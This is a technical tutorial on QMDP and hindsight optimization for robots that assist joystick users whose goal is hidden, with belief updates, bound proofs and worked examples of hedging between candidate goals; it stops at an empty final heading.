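# Hindsight optimization and QMDP approximations for assistance under goal uncertainty

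## The problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden

Shared autonomy combines a person's inputs with a robot's own decisions to achieve the person's goal. In the standard case, someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects, such as a cup on a crowded table or a bite of food on a plate. This is slow because a joystick typically has two axes and the arm can move in more ways than that, so the person has to switch between modes. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), for example, one mode moves the base of the arm and another rotates the wrist.

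A robot that can plan its own motions could take over much of this work if it knew which object the person wanted, but it usually doesn't. The person could announce the goal, but Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that goals often form a continuum (where exactly to put an object down, how large a bite to cut), and that earlier work found explicit announcements made collaboration worse. So the robot has to infer the goal from the joystick input and decide what to do in the meantime. It can wait until one object is clearly the most likely goal, which is safe but leaves the person to do the tedious part alone, or it can start helping at once and risk moving the wrong way.

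The exact solution is to take the action with the lowest expected total cost, accounting for everything the robot may still learn about the goal. This is too hard to compute in real time for a real robot arm. QMDP and hindsight optimization are two closely related approximations that replace it with a much easier calculation, in which the robot plans as if it will learn the goal right after its next action.

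### When the robot knows the goal

Let the situation x be everything the robot can see when it chooses an action: the pose of the arm, the positions of the objects, and the person's latest push on the joystick. An action a is a motor command, such as a velocity for the hand. Each action has a cost C_g(x, a) that depends on the goal g, for example one unit for every second until the hand grasps the right cup. A policy assigns an action to every situation, and its cost-to-go is the expected total cost from now until the task is finished. The total is an expectation because the arm may slip and the person's next push may vary.

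These ingredients, together with the probabilities P(x′ | x, a, g) of the next situation x′, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that an MDP allows a great deal of uncertainty about an action's effects but none about the current state.

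With the goal known, two quantities settle what the robot should do:

Q_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, g) · V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = min_a Q_g(x, a)

V_g(x) is the lowest cost-to-go the robot can achieve from x when the goal is g. Q_g(x, a) is the lowest cost-to-go if the robot takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. (Javdani and colleagues keep the person's push u as a separate argument and write Q_g(x, u, a); here it is part of x.) For example, suppose each second has a cost of 1 and the left cup is eight seconds away by the best route. Then V_left is 8. Q_left is also 8 if the robot starts along that route, but 9 if it stands still for the first second.

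The two definitions refer to each other, which looks circular but gives a method. Value iteration starts with a crude guess for V_g, computes Q_g from it, takes the minimum as a better V_g, and repeats until the numbers stop moving. Kaelbling and colleagues report that, with later payoffs discounted at a fixed rate, the number of rounds needed for the optimal policy is polynomial in the number of states and actions and in the size of the payoffs. (They maximise rewards, as most of this literature does. A reward is a negative cost, so their maximum is a minimum here.)

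### When the goal is hidden

When the goal g is hidden, the full state is the pair (x, g), but the robot sees only x. A model of sequential decisions in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The robot doesn't know the goal g, but it can base its action on x and a belief b(g), its probability distribution over the possible goals. If the possible goals are five cups on a table, the belief is five numbers that add up to one. The robot needs to remember only this belief. Kaelbling and colleagues call a correctly computed belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that further detail about past actions and observations would not improve the decision.

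Every step in Javdani and colleagues' formulation follows the same order. The person pushes the joystick, and the robot observes the push and updates its belief. Then the robot acts, the arm moves, and both see where it ends up. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar scheme of alternating turns in which either side may also do nothing.

The push is the observation, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief:

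b_new(g) = P(u | g) · b(g) / Σ_h P(u | h) · b(h)

Here P(u | g) is the probability that a person who wants g would make push u with the arm in its present pose, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate goals h so that the new belief adds up to one. Suppose there are two cups and three possible pushes, with these invented probabilities:

| Push | Person wants the left cup | Person wants the right cup |
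| --- | --- | --- |
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| forward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 for each cup and sees a push to the left. Multiplying the probability of that push under each goal by the starting belief gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the left cup and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the right. Dividing both by their total of 0.40 gives 0.75 for the left cup and 0.25 for the right. A forward push would have left the belief at 0.5, since it is equally likely under both goals.

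The probabilities in the table have to come from a model of the person. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how well the push lines up with the motion that would serve each goal. Javdani and colleagues use a maximum-entropy model, in which a push is less probable the higher it scores on the cost function of a person with that goal. They also assume that the person keeps the same goal throughout and ignores the robot's help when choosing a push. The second assumption is strong, because people do adapt to the movements of machines they operate, and it leaves all the inference to the robot.

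Updating the robot's belief about the goal can also create a feedback loop. If the robot moves the arm towards the cup it already rates as the most likely goal, and then counts that motion as evidence, it becomes more confident even though the person has done nothing new. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by computing the belief from the person's inputs only.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the formulation assumes the robot knows how the world responds to actions, which goals are possible, and how the person behaves given each goal. Their own system learns from experience and can work without any of these assumptions. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) likewise describes a POMDP in which the pilot's command is part of the observation, but the robot never explicitly infers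 a goal. Fu and colleagues keep the explicit belief but relax the fixed list of goals, using a language model to propose new candidates as the task goes on. QMDP, as used in shared autonomy, needs the explicit formulation, with a list of goals and a V_g for each.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The exact solution has the same form as the known-goal equations, with the belief added to the situation. Write V(x, b), without a subscript, for the lowest expected cost-to-go when the robot sees x and holds belief b:

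V(x, b) = min_a [ Σ_g b(g) · C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, b) · V(x′, b′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision now through the values of the decisions that follow it. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) gives the general version for rewards, and *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) gives a version over pairs of belief and visible state, like the one here.

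The first sum is the cost of the present step. The robot doesn't know which goal's cost applies, so it averages them by belief.

The second sum covers the future. P(x′ | x, a, b) is the probability of the next situation x′. Because this probability can depend on the goal, the robot again averages over goals, which gives Σ_g b(g) · P(x′ | x, a, g). Future observations enter the equation through x′, which includes the person's next push. Each possible push gives a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule, and V(x′, b′) is the best the robot can do from there.

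The two-cup example shows what the second sum contains. Say the belief in the left cup is 0.75, and the table of pushes still holds in the arm's next pose. The next push is then to the left with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, forward with probability 0.3, and to the right with probability 0.2. The belief in the left cup becomes 0.9, 0.75 or 0.375 respectively. So the robot has to work out three future values, one for each belief, and weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The three beliefs average to 0.75 again, as they must. The robot can expect to know more after the push, but it can't predict which way its belief will shift.)

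The term V(x′, b′) inside the sum contains its own minimum, so the robot commits to a single action now but can plan a different next action for each push it might see. It cannot plan a different next action for each goal, because a push is only weak evidence of the goal, and a person who pushes left may still want the right cup.

The robot's action also affects how much it will learn. A different a brings the arm to a different pose, where the table of pushes has different numbers. People who want different cups push in different directions when the arm is midway between the cups, but they all push forward when one cup is directly behind the other. The equation doesn't need a separate term for this, because better-informed beliefs lead to lower values of V(x′, b′). Kaelbling and colleagues consider it an important feature of POMDPs that there is no distinction between actions that change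 the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both.

### Only the goal is hidden, and it never changes

In the assistance problem, the robot sees everything except the goal, which stays fixed until the task is over. This is a special case of a POMDP, since a general POMDP can hide any part of the state, including the robot's own location, and the hidden part can change from step to step. Fern and colleagues call this special case a hidden-goal MDP. They describe it as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same set of states. In each episode, the assistant faces one of these MDPs without knowing which. Chen and colleagues study essentially the same structure as "POMDP-lite" and also apply it to a swinging pendulum of unknown mass and to a human driver of unknown behaviour at an intersection.

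Some assistance systems do not fit the class exactly. *NOPA* (2023), on home helpers, uses a broader model whose definition allows the goal to change during the task. It still treats the rest of the world as fully visible, as it notes earlier work on unknown goals commonly does.

Each MDP in the collection has a known goal. If the robot can compute V_g for one cup, it can do so for every cup on the table. The hard part is choosing a single action when it doesn't know which solution applies.

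### Why nobody solves it exactly

One obstacle is that beliefs are continuous, so the Bellman equation has to hold at infinitely many of them. For a fixed number of remaining steps, the value can still be represented exactly, because as a function of the belief it consists of finitely many linear pieces. But the number of pieces can grow rapidly with the number of steps. By the worst-case formula in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022), a problem with three actions and three possible observations can have 3 pieces with one step left, 81 with two, and 1,594,323 with three. Many of these pieces never affect the value and an algorithm can discard them, but Lauri and colleagues still consider exact methods of this kind suitable only up to a few dozen states.

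A robot could avoid part of this by planning only from its current belief, looking ahead through every sequence of actions and observations. After t steps there are |A|^t · |Ω|^t such histories, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. With three of each, ten steps produce about 3.5 billion histories. Javdani and colleagues run their controller 50 times a second, so ten steps cover only a fifth of a second. Their actual problem is even harder because the arm's poses and commands are continuous.

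Finding an optimal policy for a general POMDP is PSPACE-hard, and so is getting within a constant error of the optimum, according to results reviewed in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and is widely believed to have no fast algorithm. Hauskrecht notes that with no limit on the number of steps, the corresponding decision problem is undecidable. Fern and colleagues proved that planning remains hard in the worst case even when the only thing hidden is a fixed goal.

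Planning can be easier than in the worst case. Golowich and colleagues mention a problem made of two MDPs that differ only in their rewards, where planning is straightforward because the belief is a single number and a grid of values covers it well enough. The same should hold for a choice between two cups if the arm has only a modest number of poses. But the grid grows quickly with the number of goals. In steps of one tenth, it has 11 beliefs for two goals and 92,378 for ten, and the robot would need all of them for every pose. Golowich and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for problems in which observations always carry some information about the hidden state, but that condition fails when the arm faces two cups in a line and the user's pushes are the same for both.

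Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, argues that sampling-based solvers have made good approximate solutions practical for many realistic robot problems. The case for using a cruder approximation in shared autonomy therefore depends on its speed and on whether its answers are good enough.

### Predict-then-act

Most systems have avoided the belief equation. In predict-then-act assistance, the robot settles on one goal and then helps only with that goal. In the blending version, which Fu and colleagues describe as a common approach, the robot takes the most likely goal, computes the motion r that would serve it, and executes α · r + (1 − α) · u, where u is the person's own input. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and in many systems it grows with the robot's confidence. A recent related method, from *Intent-Informed Model Predictive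 Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), adjusts the level of autonomy by the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out it is. Other systems switch to full automation at some trigger. CASPER, which Fu and colleagues use as a comparison, infers a single skill and object with a vision-language model and automates the whole skill once the intent is confirmed. These methods need little computation, since the robot plans for one goal at a time, and they work well in simple scenes with few goals. In a cluttered scene, the belief may stay spread out until the hand has almost arrived. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, a predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold, and it provided assistance for only 31% of the time.

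## QMDP and hindsight optimization defined and told apart

### The QMDP rule

QMDP also solves the task for one goal at a time, but the robot doesn't settle on a goal before it acts. It scores each action under every goal, averages the scores by belief, and takes the action with the lowest average:

a_QMDP = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

The argmin is the action that minimizes the expression. The usual reference for the rule is *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The name QMDP refers to the Q function of an ordinary MDP.

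Suppose two cups are each eight seconds away, one to the left and one to the right, and the robot's belief is 0.6 for the left cup and 0.4 for the right. The table gives invented costs, in seconds, for three directions the hand could move during the next second.

| Next action | Q_left | Q_right | Average by belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| towards the left cup | 8 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| straight ahead | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
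| towards the right cup | 9.5 | 8 | 8.9 |

Moving towards the left cup is best if the person wants that cup, but it wastes a second and a half if they don't. Moving straight ahead wastes half a second either way. QMDP picks straight ahead because it has the lowest average waste.

As an algorithm, QMDP has one slow step and three fast ones:

1. Before the task begins, compute Q_g for every goal, by value iteration or from a formula if there is one.
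2. Observe the situation x, including the person's latest push, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.
3. For each action, multiply Q_g(x, a) by b(g) and add up the results over the goals.
4. Execute the action with the lowest sum and return to step 2.

QMDP's slow step, value iteration, takes much less computation for assistance than for POMDPs in general. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* (2022) lists one round as taking on the order of |A|² · |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of full states, including the hidden part. A task with 1,000 situations and ten goals has 10,000 full states, so it has 100 million pairs of states. But a person's goal never changes, so no action leads to a state with a different goal. The robot can therefore solve ten separate problems with a million pairs each, or 10 million in total, and the work grows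 in proportion to the number of goals.

The same is true of step 3, which takes 1,000 multiplications with ten goals and 100 candidate motions. An eleventh goal adds one more MDP to solve beforehand and one more term to each sum. It would double the number of points in a grid of beliefs with steps of one tenth.

For a fixed action, the QMDP average is a linear function of the belief. If b is the belief in the left cup, moving left scores 9.5 − 1.5b, moving straight ahead scores 8.5, and moving right scores 8 + 1.5b. The QMDP value at each belief is the lowest of these three lines. There is one line per action however far ahead the robot plans, whereas the exact value can gain linear pieces with each extra step of planning.

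If the goals form a continuum, such as all the places on a table where someone might put down a plate, the sum becomes an integral. The robot can approximate it by drawing many goals from its belief and averaging their Q_g values. *Offline Belief State Planning* adds that Q can also be approximated, for example by a neural network, when there are too many states to list.

### Exchanging the minimum and the average

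QMDP may look like a rule of thumb, but a single change to the exact problem produces it. Let J_g(π) be the expected cost-to-go from the present situation if the robot follows policy π and the person's goal is g. The policy may respond to everything the robot sees along the way, but not to the goal itself. The exact value under a hidden goal is then

V(x, b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) · J_g(π)

This is the same V(x, b) as in the Bellman equation over beliefs, written as one choice of a whole policy instead of a choice at every step. It is hard to compute because a single policy has to serve all the goals. Javdani and colleagues switch the order of the minimum and the expectation:

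Σ_g b(g) · min_π J_g(π) = Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x)

Each goal now has its own minimum, and so its own policy. Each minimum is a known-goal value that the robot can compute separately.

The table of cups shows the effect. Averaging each row and then taking the lowest average gives 8.5. Taking the lowest number in each column and then averaging gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 8. The second result is lower because it combines moving left in one column with moving right in the other, which a robot could only do if it already knew which cup the person wanted.

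QMDP makes the exchange one step later. The robot has to choose a single action now for all the goals, so the minimum over a is outside the sum in the QMDP rule. Only the costs after that action, the V_g(x′) inside Q_g, come from separate policies for each goal. Using these costs assumes that the robot will learn the goal right after its next action. In fact, the robot only sees another push, updates its belief a little, and plans again on the same assumption.

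### Why the estimate is optimistic

Planning with knowledge that the robot won't have can only make the task look cheaper. To prove this, take any policy π that doesn't use the goal. For each goal g, V_g(x) ≤ J_g(π), because V_g(x) is the lowest cost-to-go that any policy can achieve when the goal is g. Multiplying by b(g) and adding up over the goals gives

Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x) ≤ Σ_g b(g) · J_g(π)

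This holds for every such policy. For the best one, the right-hand side equals V(x, b), so the average of the known-goal values is never above the true optimum.

A little more work extends the result to the QMDP score of an action. Let Q(x, b, a) be the exact expected cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally on whatever beliefs the robot comes to hold:

Q(x, b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, b) · V(x′, b′)

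By the result just proved, V(x′, b′) is at least Σ_g b′(g) · V_g(x′), so putting this sum in its place can only lower the right-hand side. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x′ | x, a, b) · b′(g) = b(g) · P(x′ | x, a, g)

since both sides are the probability that the goal is g and the next situation is x′. With this substitution the right-hand side becomes

Σ_g b(g) · [ C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, g) · V_g(x′) ] = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

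The QMDP score of every action is therefore at most its exact cost. Taking the lowest value over actions gives the full ordering:

Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x) ≤ min_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a) ≤ V(x, b)

The left inequality holds because one shared action can't do better than the best action for each goal. In the example, the two estimates are 8 and 8.5 seconds, so the true optimum is at least 8.5 seconds.

*Offline Belief State Planning* states the result for rewards, where an optimistic estimate is an upper bound, and credits the proof to Hauskrecht. According to the chapter, the bound can fail in problems without a fixed end if value iteration stops before converging, and the remedy is to start from an optimistic guess. If no step has a negative cost, as when cost is measured in seconds, zero is such a guess, and every later iteration stays at or below V_g.

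The bound applies to the robot's estimate, not its performance. A robot that follows QMDP averages at least V(x, b), because no policy averages less. The optimum therefore lies between QMDP's prediction and the robot's actual average. If QMDP predicts 8.5 seconds and the robot averages 8.9 in a simulation of the same model, a perfect planner could save at most 0.4 seconds.

### Hindsight optimization as first defined

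Hindsight optimization comes from the control of communication networks. A router that handles several classes of traffic has to decide which packet to send next without knowing what will arrive later. A statistical model of the traffic can't predict the arrivals exactly, but it can generate traces, each a complete record of one possible sequence of arrivals. Given a single trace, finding the best schedule is an optimization problem with no uncertainty.

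Chong, Givan and Chang (2000), in *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization*, built a controller on this idea. For each trace, they find the control that an optimal controller would apply if it had seen the whole trace beforehand. They average the results over many traces and select the control with the best average. They report good results on multiclass scheduling and congestion control. Chang, in *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*, presents hindsight optimization as a method for fully or partially observable MDPs. At each decision, the controller looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the best action it finds for that horizon, and repeats the process from the new situation.

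*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applies hindsight optimization to planning problems in which the planner's own actions have uncertain outcomes. Because what happens depends on what the planner does, a future has to specify which outcome would follow from every action available in every state at every time step. Each action then has exactly one result, so a standard non-probabilistic planner can look for the best plan. Yoon and colleagues found that on many problems their planner beat several others, including FF-Replan, which plans in a single deterministic version of the problem and makes a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. They also give examples in which hindsight optimization goes wrong.

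Applied to assistance, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a goal g from the belief and a future ω, which fixes every other chance event.
2. For each action a, find the cheapest plan that begins with a, given g and ω. Call its cost c_g(x, a, ω).
3. Repeat for many draws, average the costs for each action, and execute the action with the lowest average.

With enough draws, the score of an action approaches

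H(x, b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · E_ω[ c_g(x, a, ω) ]

where E_ω is the average over futures. This is another exchange of a minimum and an average, but it goes further than QMDP's. In QMDP, each goal has its own policy, and that policy still has to cope with chance. In hindsight optimization, every combination of a goal and a future has its own plan.

The proof of the bound carries over. Fix a goal and take the best policy for it after action a, whose expected cost is Q_g(x, a). In any single future, this policy costs at least as much as the cheapest plan for that future. Averaging over futures gives E_ω[c_g(x, a, ω)] ≤ Q_g(x, a), and averaging over goals gives

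H(x, b, a) ≤ Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a) ≤ Q(x, b, a)

So hindsight optimization is at least as optimistic as QMDP for every action. (This is true of the full average. The average of a few samples can come out too high by luck.)

A more optimistic estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision. If the estimate is too low by the same amount for every action, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some actions benefit more than others from knowledge the robot won't have.

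### Two routes to a known goal

The difference between the methods is easiest to see when the goal is known. In this invented example, the robot knows the person wants the left cup, and the hand can take either of two routes to it. Route 1 runs through a narrow gap, where half the time the hand gets through cleanly, at a cost of 2, and otherwise it slips, at a cost of 10. Chance decides which happens after the hand has entered the gap and can no longer turn back. Route 2 goes around the gap and always costs 5.

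The expected cost of route 1 is (2 + 10) / 2 = 6, so the robot should take route 2, which has a cost of 5. QMDP also chooses route 2. With all the belief on one goal, its formula reduces to that goal's Q_g, which value iteration has already averaged over the slip. QMDP therefore gives the fork the correct value of 5.

Hindsight optimization values the fork by solving each future separately. In futures where the hand would get through, the lowest-cost plan is route 1, with a cost of 2. In futures where it would slip, the lowest-cost plan is route 2, with a cost of 5. The average is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. No policy can achieve this average, because the robot would have to know whether the hand would slip before choosing a route.

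The wrong value causes a mistake one step before the fork, not at the fork itself. At the fork, the choice of route is the next action, and hindsight optimization scores each action over all futures. Route 1 gets 6 and route 2 gets 5, so the robot takes route 2. But suppose that one step earlier the robot could either move to the fork at no cost or take a third route that always costs 4. Hindsight optimization compares 3.5 for the fork with 4 for the third route and sends the robot to the fork, where it then incurs a cost of 5. QMDP values the fork at 5, so it chooses the third route.

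QMDP gets this right only because the slip is a chance event in the future. Suppose instead that route 1 may be slow because an object is already standing in the gap, out of the camera's view. If the model includes the object as part of the hidden state, with a belief of 0.5 that it is there, QMDP assumes that the robot will learn whether it is there after the next action. One step before the fork, QMDP also values the fork at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and makes the same mistake. Adding more hidden facts to the model, such as obstacles or the person's skill, creates more ways for QMDP to make this error.

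The two methods also need very different amounts of computation. QMDP does most of its computation in advance and then looks up Q_g, while hindsight optimization has to make new plans at every decision. With 30 futures and 100 candidate motions, a controller that runs 50 times a second would need 150,000 plans per second. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, call the technique computationally very expensive even though it has worked well in many difficult domains. However, it plans only from the present situation and never needs a value for every possible state, so it can be used in problems where value iteration would be infeasible.

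### Why shared autonomy uses both names for one rule

Now suppose that the goal is the only thing the robot is uncertain about. The arm moves exactly as commanded, and the person's future pushes either follow a known course or don't occur. Then there is nothing left for ω to fix. A future consists of a goal and nothing else, and the cheapest plan that starts with a, given g, costs exactly Q_g(x, a). The score becomes

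H(x, b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

which is the QMDP score. The two methods therefore choose the same action.

They can still differ in practice if the robot samples goals. In the example with two cups and a belief of 0.6, moving left is better than moving straight ahead only when the weight on the left cup is above two thirds. If the robot draws 100 goals, it has about a 9% chance of drawing the left cup 67 or more times and moving left by mistake. With a short list of goals, the robot doesn't need to sample, since it can go through all of them and weight each by its probability.

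Javdani and colleagues use the names interchangeably, and their experiments meet these conditions. In their teleoperation tasks, the hand's next pose follows deterministically from the person's and the robot's commanded velocities. They also compute Q_g as if the person will stop giving input and the robot will finish the task alone, which leaves the goal as the only uncertainty.

They also mention a version that draws the person's pushes from a random model, and they call it the standard QMDP approach for their problem. In that version, QMDP and hindsight optimization would be different methods. QMDP would average over the possible pushes. Hindsight optimization would fix the whole sequence of pushes in advance and plan around it, so the robot could prepare for a mistaken push that the person hasn't made yet.

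The proof of the bound requires V_g and V(x, b) to use the same model of the person. If V_g assumes that the person stops giving input, but the real person keeps pushing the hand towards the cup, the task may take less time than V_g predicts. The average is then no longer guaranteed to be an optimistic estimate for the real task.

### The most likely goal and the sampled goal

Two other rules use the same belief and the same Q_g as QMDP but can choose different actions. One is predict-then-act in its plainest form, which acts on the most likely goal alone:

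g* = argmax_g b(g), then a = argmin_a Q_g*(x, a)

In the two-cup example, this rule moves the hand to the left. It would do the same whether the belief in the left cup were 0.51 or 0.99, because it uses only the ranking of the goals. QMDP moves straight ahead until the belief in the left cup passes two thirds, after which the two rules agree.

With many goals, even the most likely one may have a probability below one half. If one of five cups has a probability of 0.24 and the others have 0.19 each, the rule commits to the wrong cup 76% of the time.

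The rule also ignores how bad a mistake would be. Suppose moving towards the left cup would knock over the right one, which adds 20 seconds if the person wanted the right one. Q_right for that action rises from 9.5 to 29.5, and its QMDP score at a belief of 0.6 rises from 8.6 to 16.6. QMDP now avoids the move until the belief in the left cup is about 0.98. The most-likely-goal rule still makes the move at 0.51 because it doesn't use Q_right. A fixed confidence threshold would delay the move, but it doesn't reflect how bad a particular mistake would be either.

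The other rule is to draw a goal at random from the belief and take the best action for that goal. In the example, the hand moves left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. It never moves straight ahead, because that isn't the best action for either cup. Its average score is 0.6 × 8.6 + 0.4 × 8.9 = 8.72, against 8.5 for QMDP. Sampling can never beat QMDP on this score, because the average of the actions' scores can't be lower than the lowest one. Another problem is that the hand would keep changing direction, about 24 times a second if the robot draws a new goal 50 times a second and its belief stays at 0.6.

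Sampling a goal and hindsight optimization both draw goals from the belief, but hindsight optimization averages the costs over many draws before it chooses an action. With only one draw, and with the goal as the only uncertainty, it becomes the sampling rule. Sampling is also used elsewhere, under the name Thompson sampling, in problems where the value of an option can be learned only by trying it. There, random draws make sure that every plausible option gets tried.

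The names QMDP and hindsight optimization get mixed up in published work. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) studied people learning to steer a cursor with a glove that tracks 20 joint angles of the hand. Before a movement, the system can vibrate one fingertip as a hint to move that finger more. The hidden state is the person's current skill, which changes from trial to trial and is modeled as one of seven levels.

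Kamboj and colleagues say that they solve this POMDP with QMDP. As in QMDP, they first solve the underlying MDP as if the skill level were visible, which gives a value for each action at each level. But they then write that QMDP "samples a state from the posterior belief and applies the associated optimal action". According to their description of the experiment, the system drew a skill level from the belief, then drew a finger from a distribution that favours the better actions for that level. To guard against errors in a model fitted to limited data, they used this distribution instead of always taking the optimal action.

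This is the sampling rule, whereas QMDP would have averaged the value of each of the six actions (a nudge to one of five fingers, or no nudge) over the seven skill levels and picked the action with the highest average. The choice between the two rules probably matters less here than for a robot arm, since the system decides once per trial and nudging a different finger on the next trial does no harm. But the study's results, including a lower reaching error than in either comparison group at a 10% significance level, are evidence about sampling from the belief, not about QMDP.

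## How the approximation serves several goals at once

When QMDP moved the hand straight ahead in the two-cup example, it was hedging, which means taking an action that makes progress towards several candidate goals. Such actions result from the averaging in the QMDP rule, which contains no instruction to look for them.

### Two objects on a grid

In this invented example, a robot hand starts at (0, 0) on a grid. Two objects are ahead of it, one to the left at (−2, 6) and one to the right at (2, 6). At each step, the hand either moves one cell horizontally or vertically or stays where it is, and every step has a cost of 1. Both objects are eight steps away, and the robot assigns each a probability of one half of being the user's goal.

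| Next action | Q_left | Q_right | Average by belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forward | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| left | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| right | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| wait | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A step forward brings the hand closer to both objects, so the total stays at 8 whichever one the person wants. A step to the left is just as good if the person wants the left object, but otherwise the hand has to undo it, which raises the total to 10. On average, stepping left is no better than waiting. The robot therefore moves forward even though it doesn't know which object the person wants.

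It would also move forward if it were 95% sure of the left object, since a step to the left would still score 8.1. Even if the left object is certain to be the goal, starting forward doesn't lengthen the route, because the six forward steps and two sideways steps can come in any order. Of the 28 shortest routes to the left object, 21 begin with a forward step. A planner that considers only the left object rates all 28 equally, but including the right object in the average favors the 21 that start forward.

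The same reasoning applies until the hand reaches (0, 6). The objects are now two cells to either side, and no move brings the hand closer to both. A step to the left leads to a total of 2 if the person wants the left object and 4 if they want the right one, so it scores 3, the same as waiting. The robot's choice then depends on how its program breaks ties. The tie disappears once the person's pushes favour one object. If the robot assigns the left object a probability of 0.75, a step to the left scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, while waiting still scores 3.

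### The best direction for a hand that moves freely

A real hand can move in any direction. Suppose the cost-to-go for each goal is simply the straight-line distance to it, and let n_g be the unit vector (an arrow of length one) that points from the hand to goal g. A small movement δ shortens the distance to g by about δ · n_g, which is the part of the movement that points towards g. The belief-weighted average of the distances therefore shrinks by about δ · w, where

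w = Σ_g b(g) · n_g

For movements of a given small size, δ · w is largest when δ points along w, so the best direction is that of w, the belief-weighted sum of the unit vectors to the goals. Moving in this direction reduces the average distance by the length of w per unit of movement. That length is 1 if all the likely goals lie in the same direction, and less otherwise.

If two equally likely goals lie 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead, the sideways parts of their unit vectors cancel. Each forward part is cos 30°, or 0.87, so the robot moves straight ahead and makes 0.87 of the progress it would make towards a known goal. If the goals are on directly opposite sides of the hand, the unit vectors cancel completely and w is zero.

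For unequal beliefs, let c be the difference between the two probabilities and θ the angle of each goal from straight ahead. The forward part of w is cos θ and the sideways part is c · sin θ, which gives a length of √(cos² θ + c² sin² θ):

| Angle of each goal from straight ahead | c = 0 (equal beliefs) | c = 0.5 | c = 1 (one goal certain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1 |
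| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, illustrate this effect by plotting assistance against confidence for two goals. They define confidence as the highest goal probability minus the lowest, which equals c for two goals. When the hand is directly between the goals, assistance starts at zero and rises linearly with confidence, as in the last row of the table. When the hand is further back, moving forward helps with both goals, so the robot makes progress even at zero confidence.

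When the robot is between the goals, its behavior can be interpreted as a blend of the person's input and the robot's autonomy, weighted by confidence. Predict-then-act systems often build in such a blend. With this approximation, the blend results from averaging over the goals, and only where the goals have no useful direction in common.

The length of w changes the amount of help only if the controller uses it for that purpose. A hand that always moved at full speed, for example, would do so for any nonzero w. Javdani and colleagues' controller also penalises departures from the person's command, so a shorter w leads to weaker assistance. When w is zero, the person's command still moves the hand and gives the robot new evidence about the goal.

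### What the hedge costs

On the grid, the forward steps did not lengthen the trip to either object. They do when the hand can move diagonally, because the shortest route to either object is then a straight line of length 6.32. Suppose the robot learns the goal after the hand has travelled 3 units. If the hand has hedged by going straight ahead, the whole trip is 6.61 units for either object, a loss of 0.28. If it has headed for the left object, it loses nothing when the person wants that object and 0.99 when the person wants the other. With equal beliefs, the average loss from committing is 0.50, nearly twice the loss from hedging.

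The robot also doesn't have to choose between these two headings. At a belief of 0.75 in the left object, w points 9.5 degrees to the left of straight ahead, while the object is 18.4 degrees to the left. As the belief grows, the heading turns smoothly towards the more likely object, without the robot ever switching from one plan to another.

The longer the hand keeps going straight ahead, the more it lengthens the trip. If it went all the way to (0, 6) before turning, the trip would be 8 units long, 1.68 more than the direct route. But the length of w also falls as the hand approaches, from 0.95 at the start to 0.71 when the hand is two units short of the row of objects and 0.45 when it is one unit short. The robot therefore helps less with the forward motion as the directions to the objects diverge, which is also where a person's pushes towards them differ most.

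### How the shape of the cost changes the hedge

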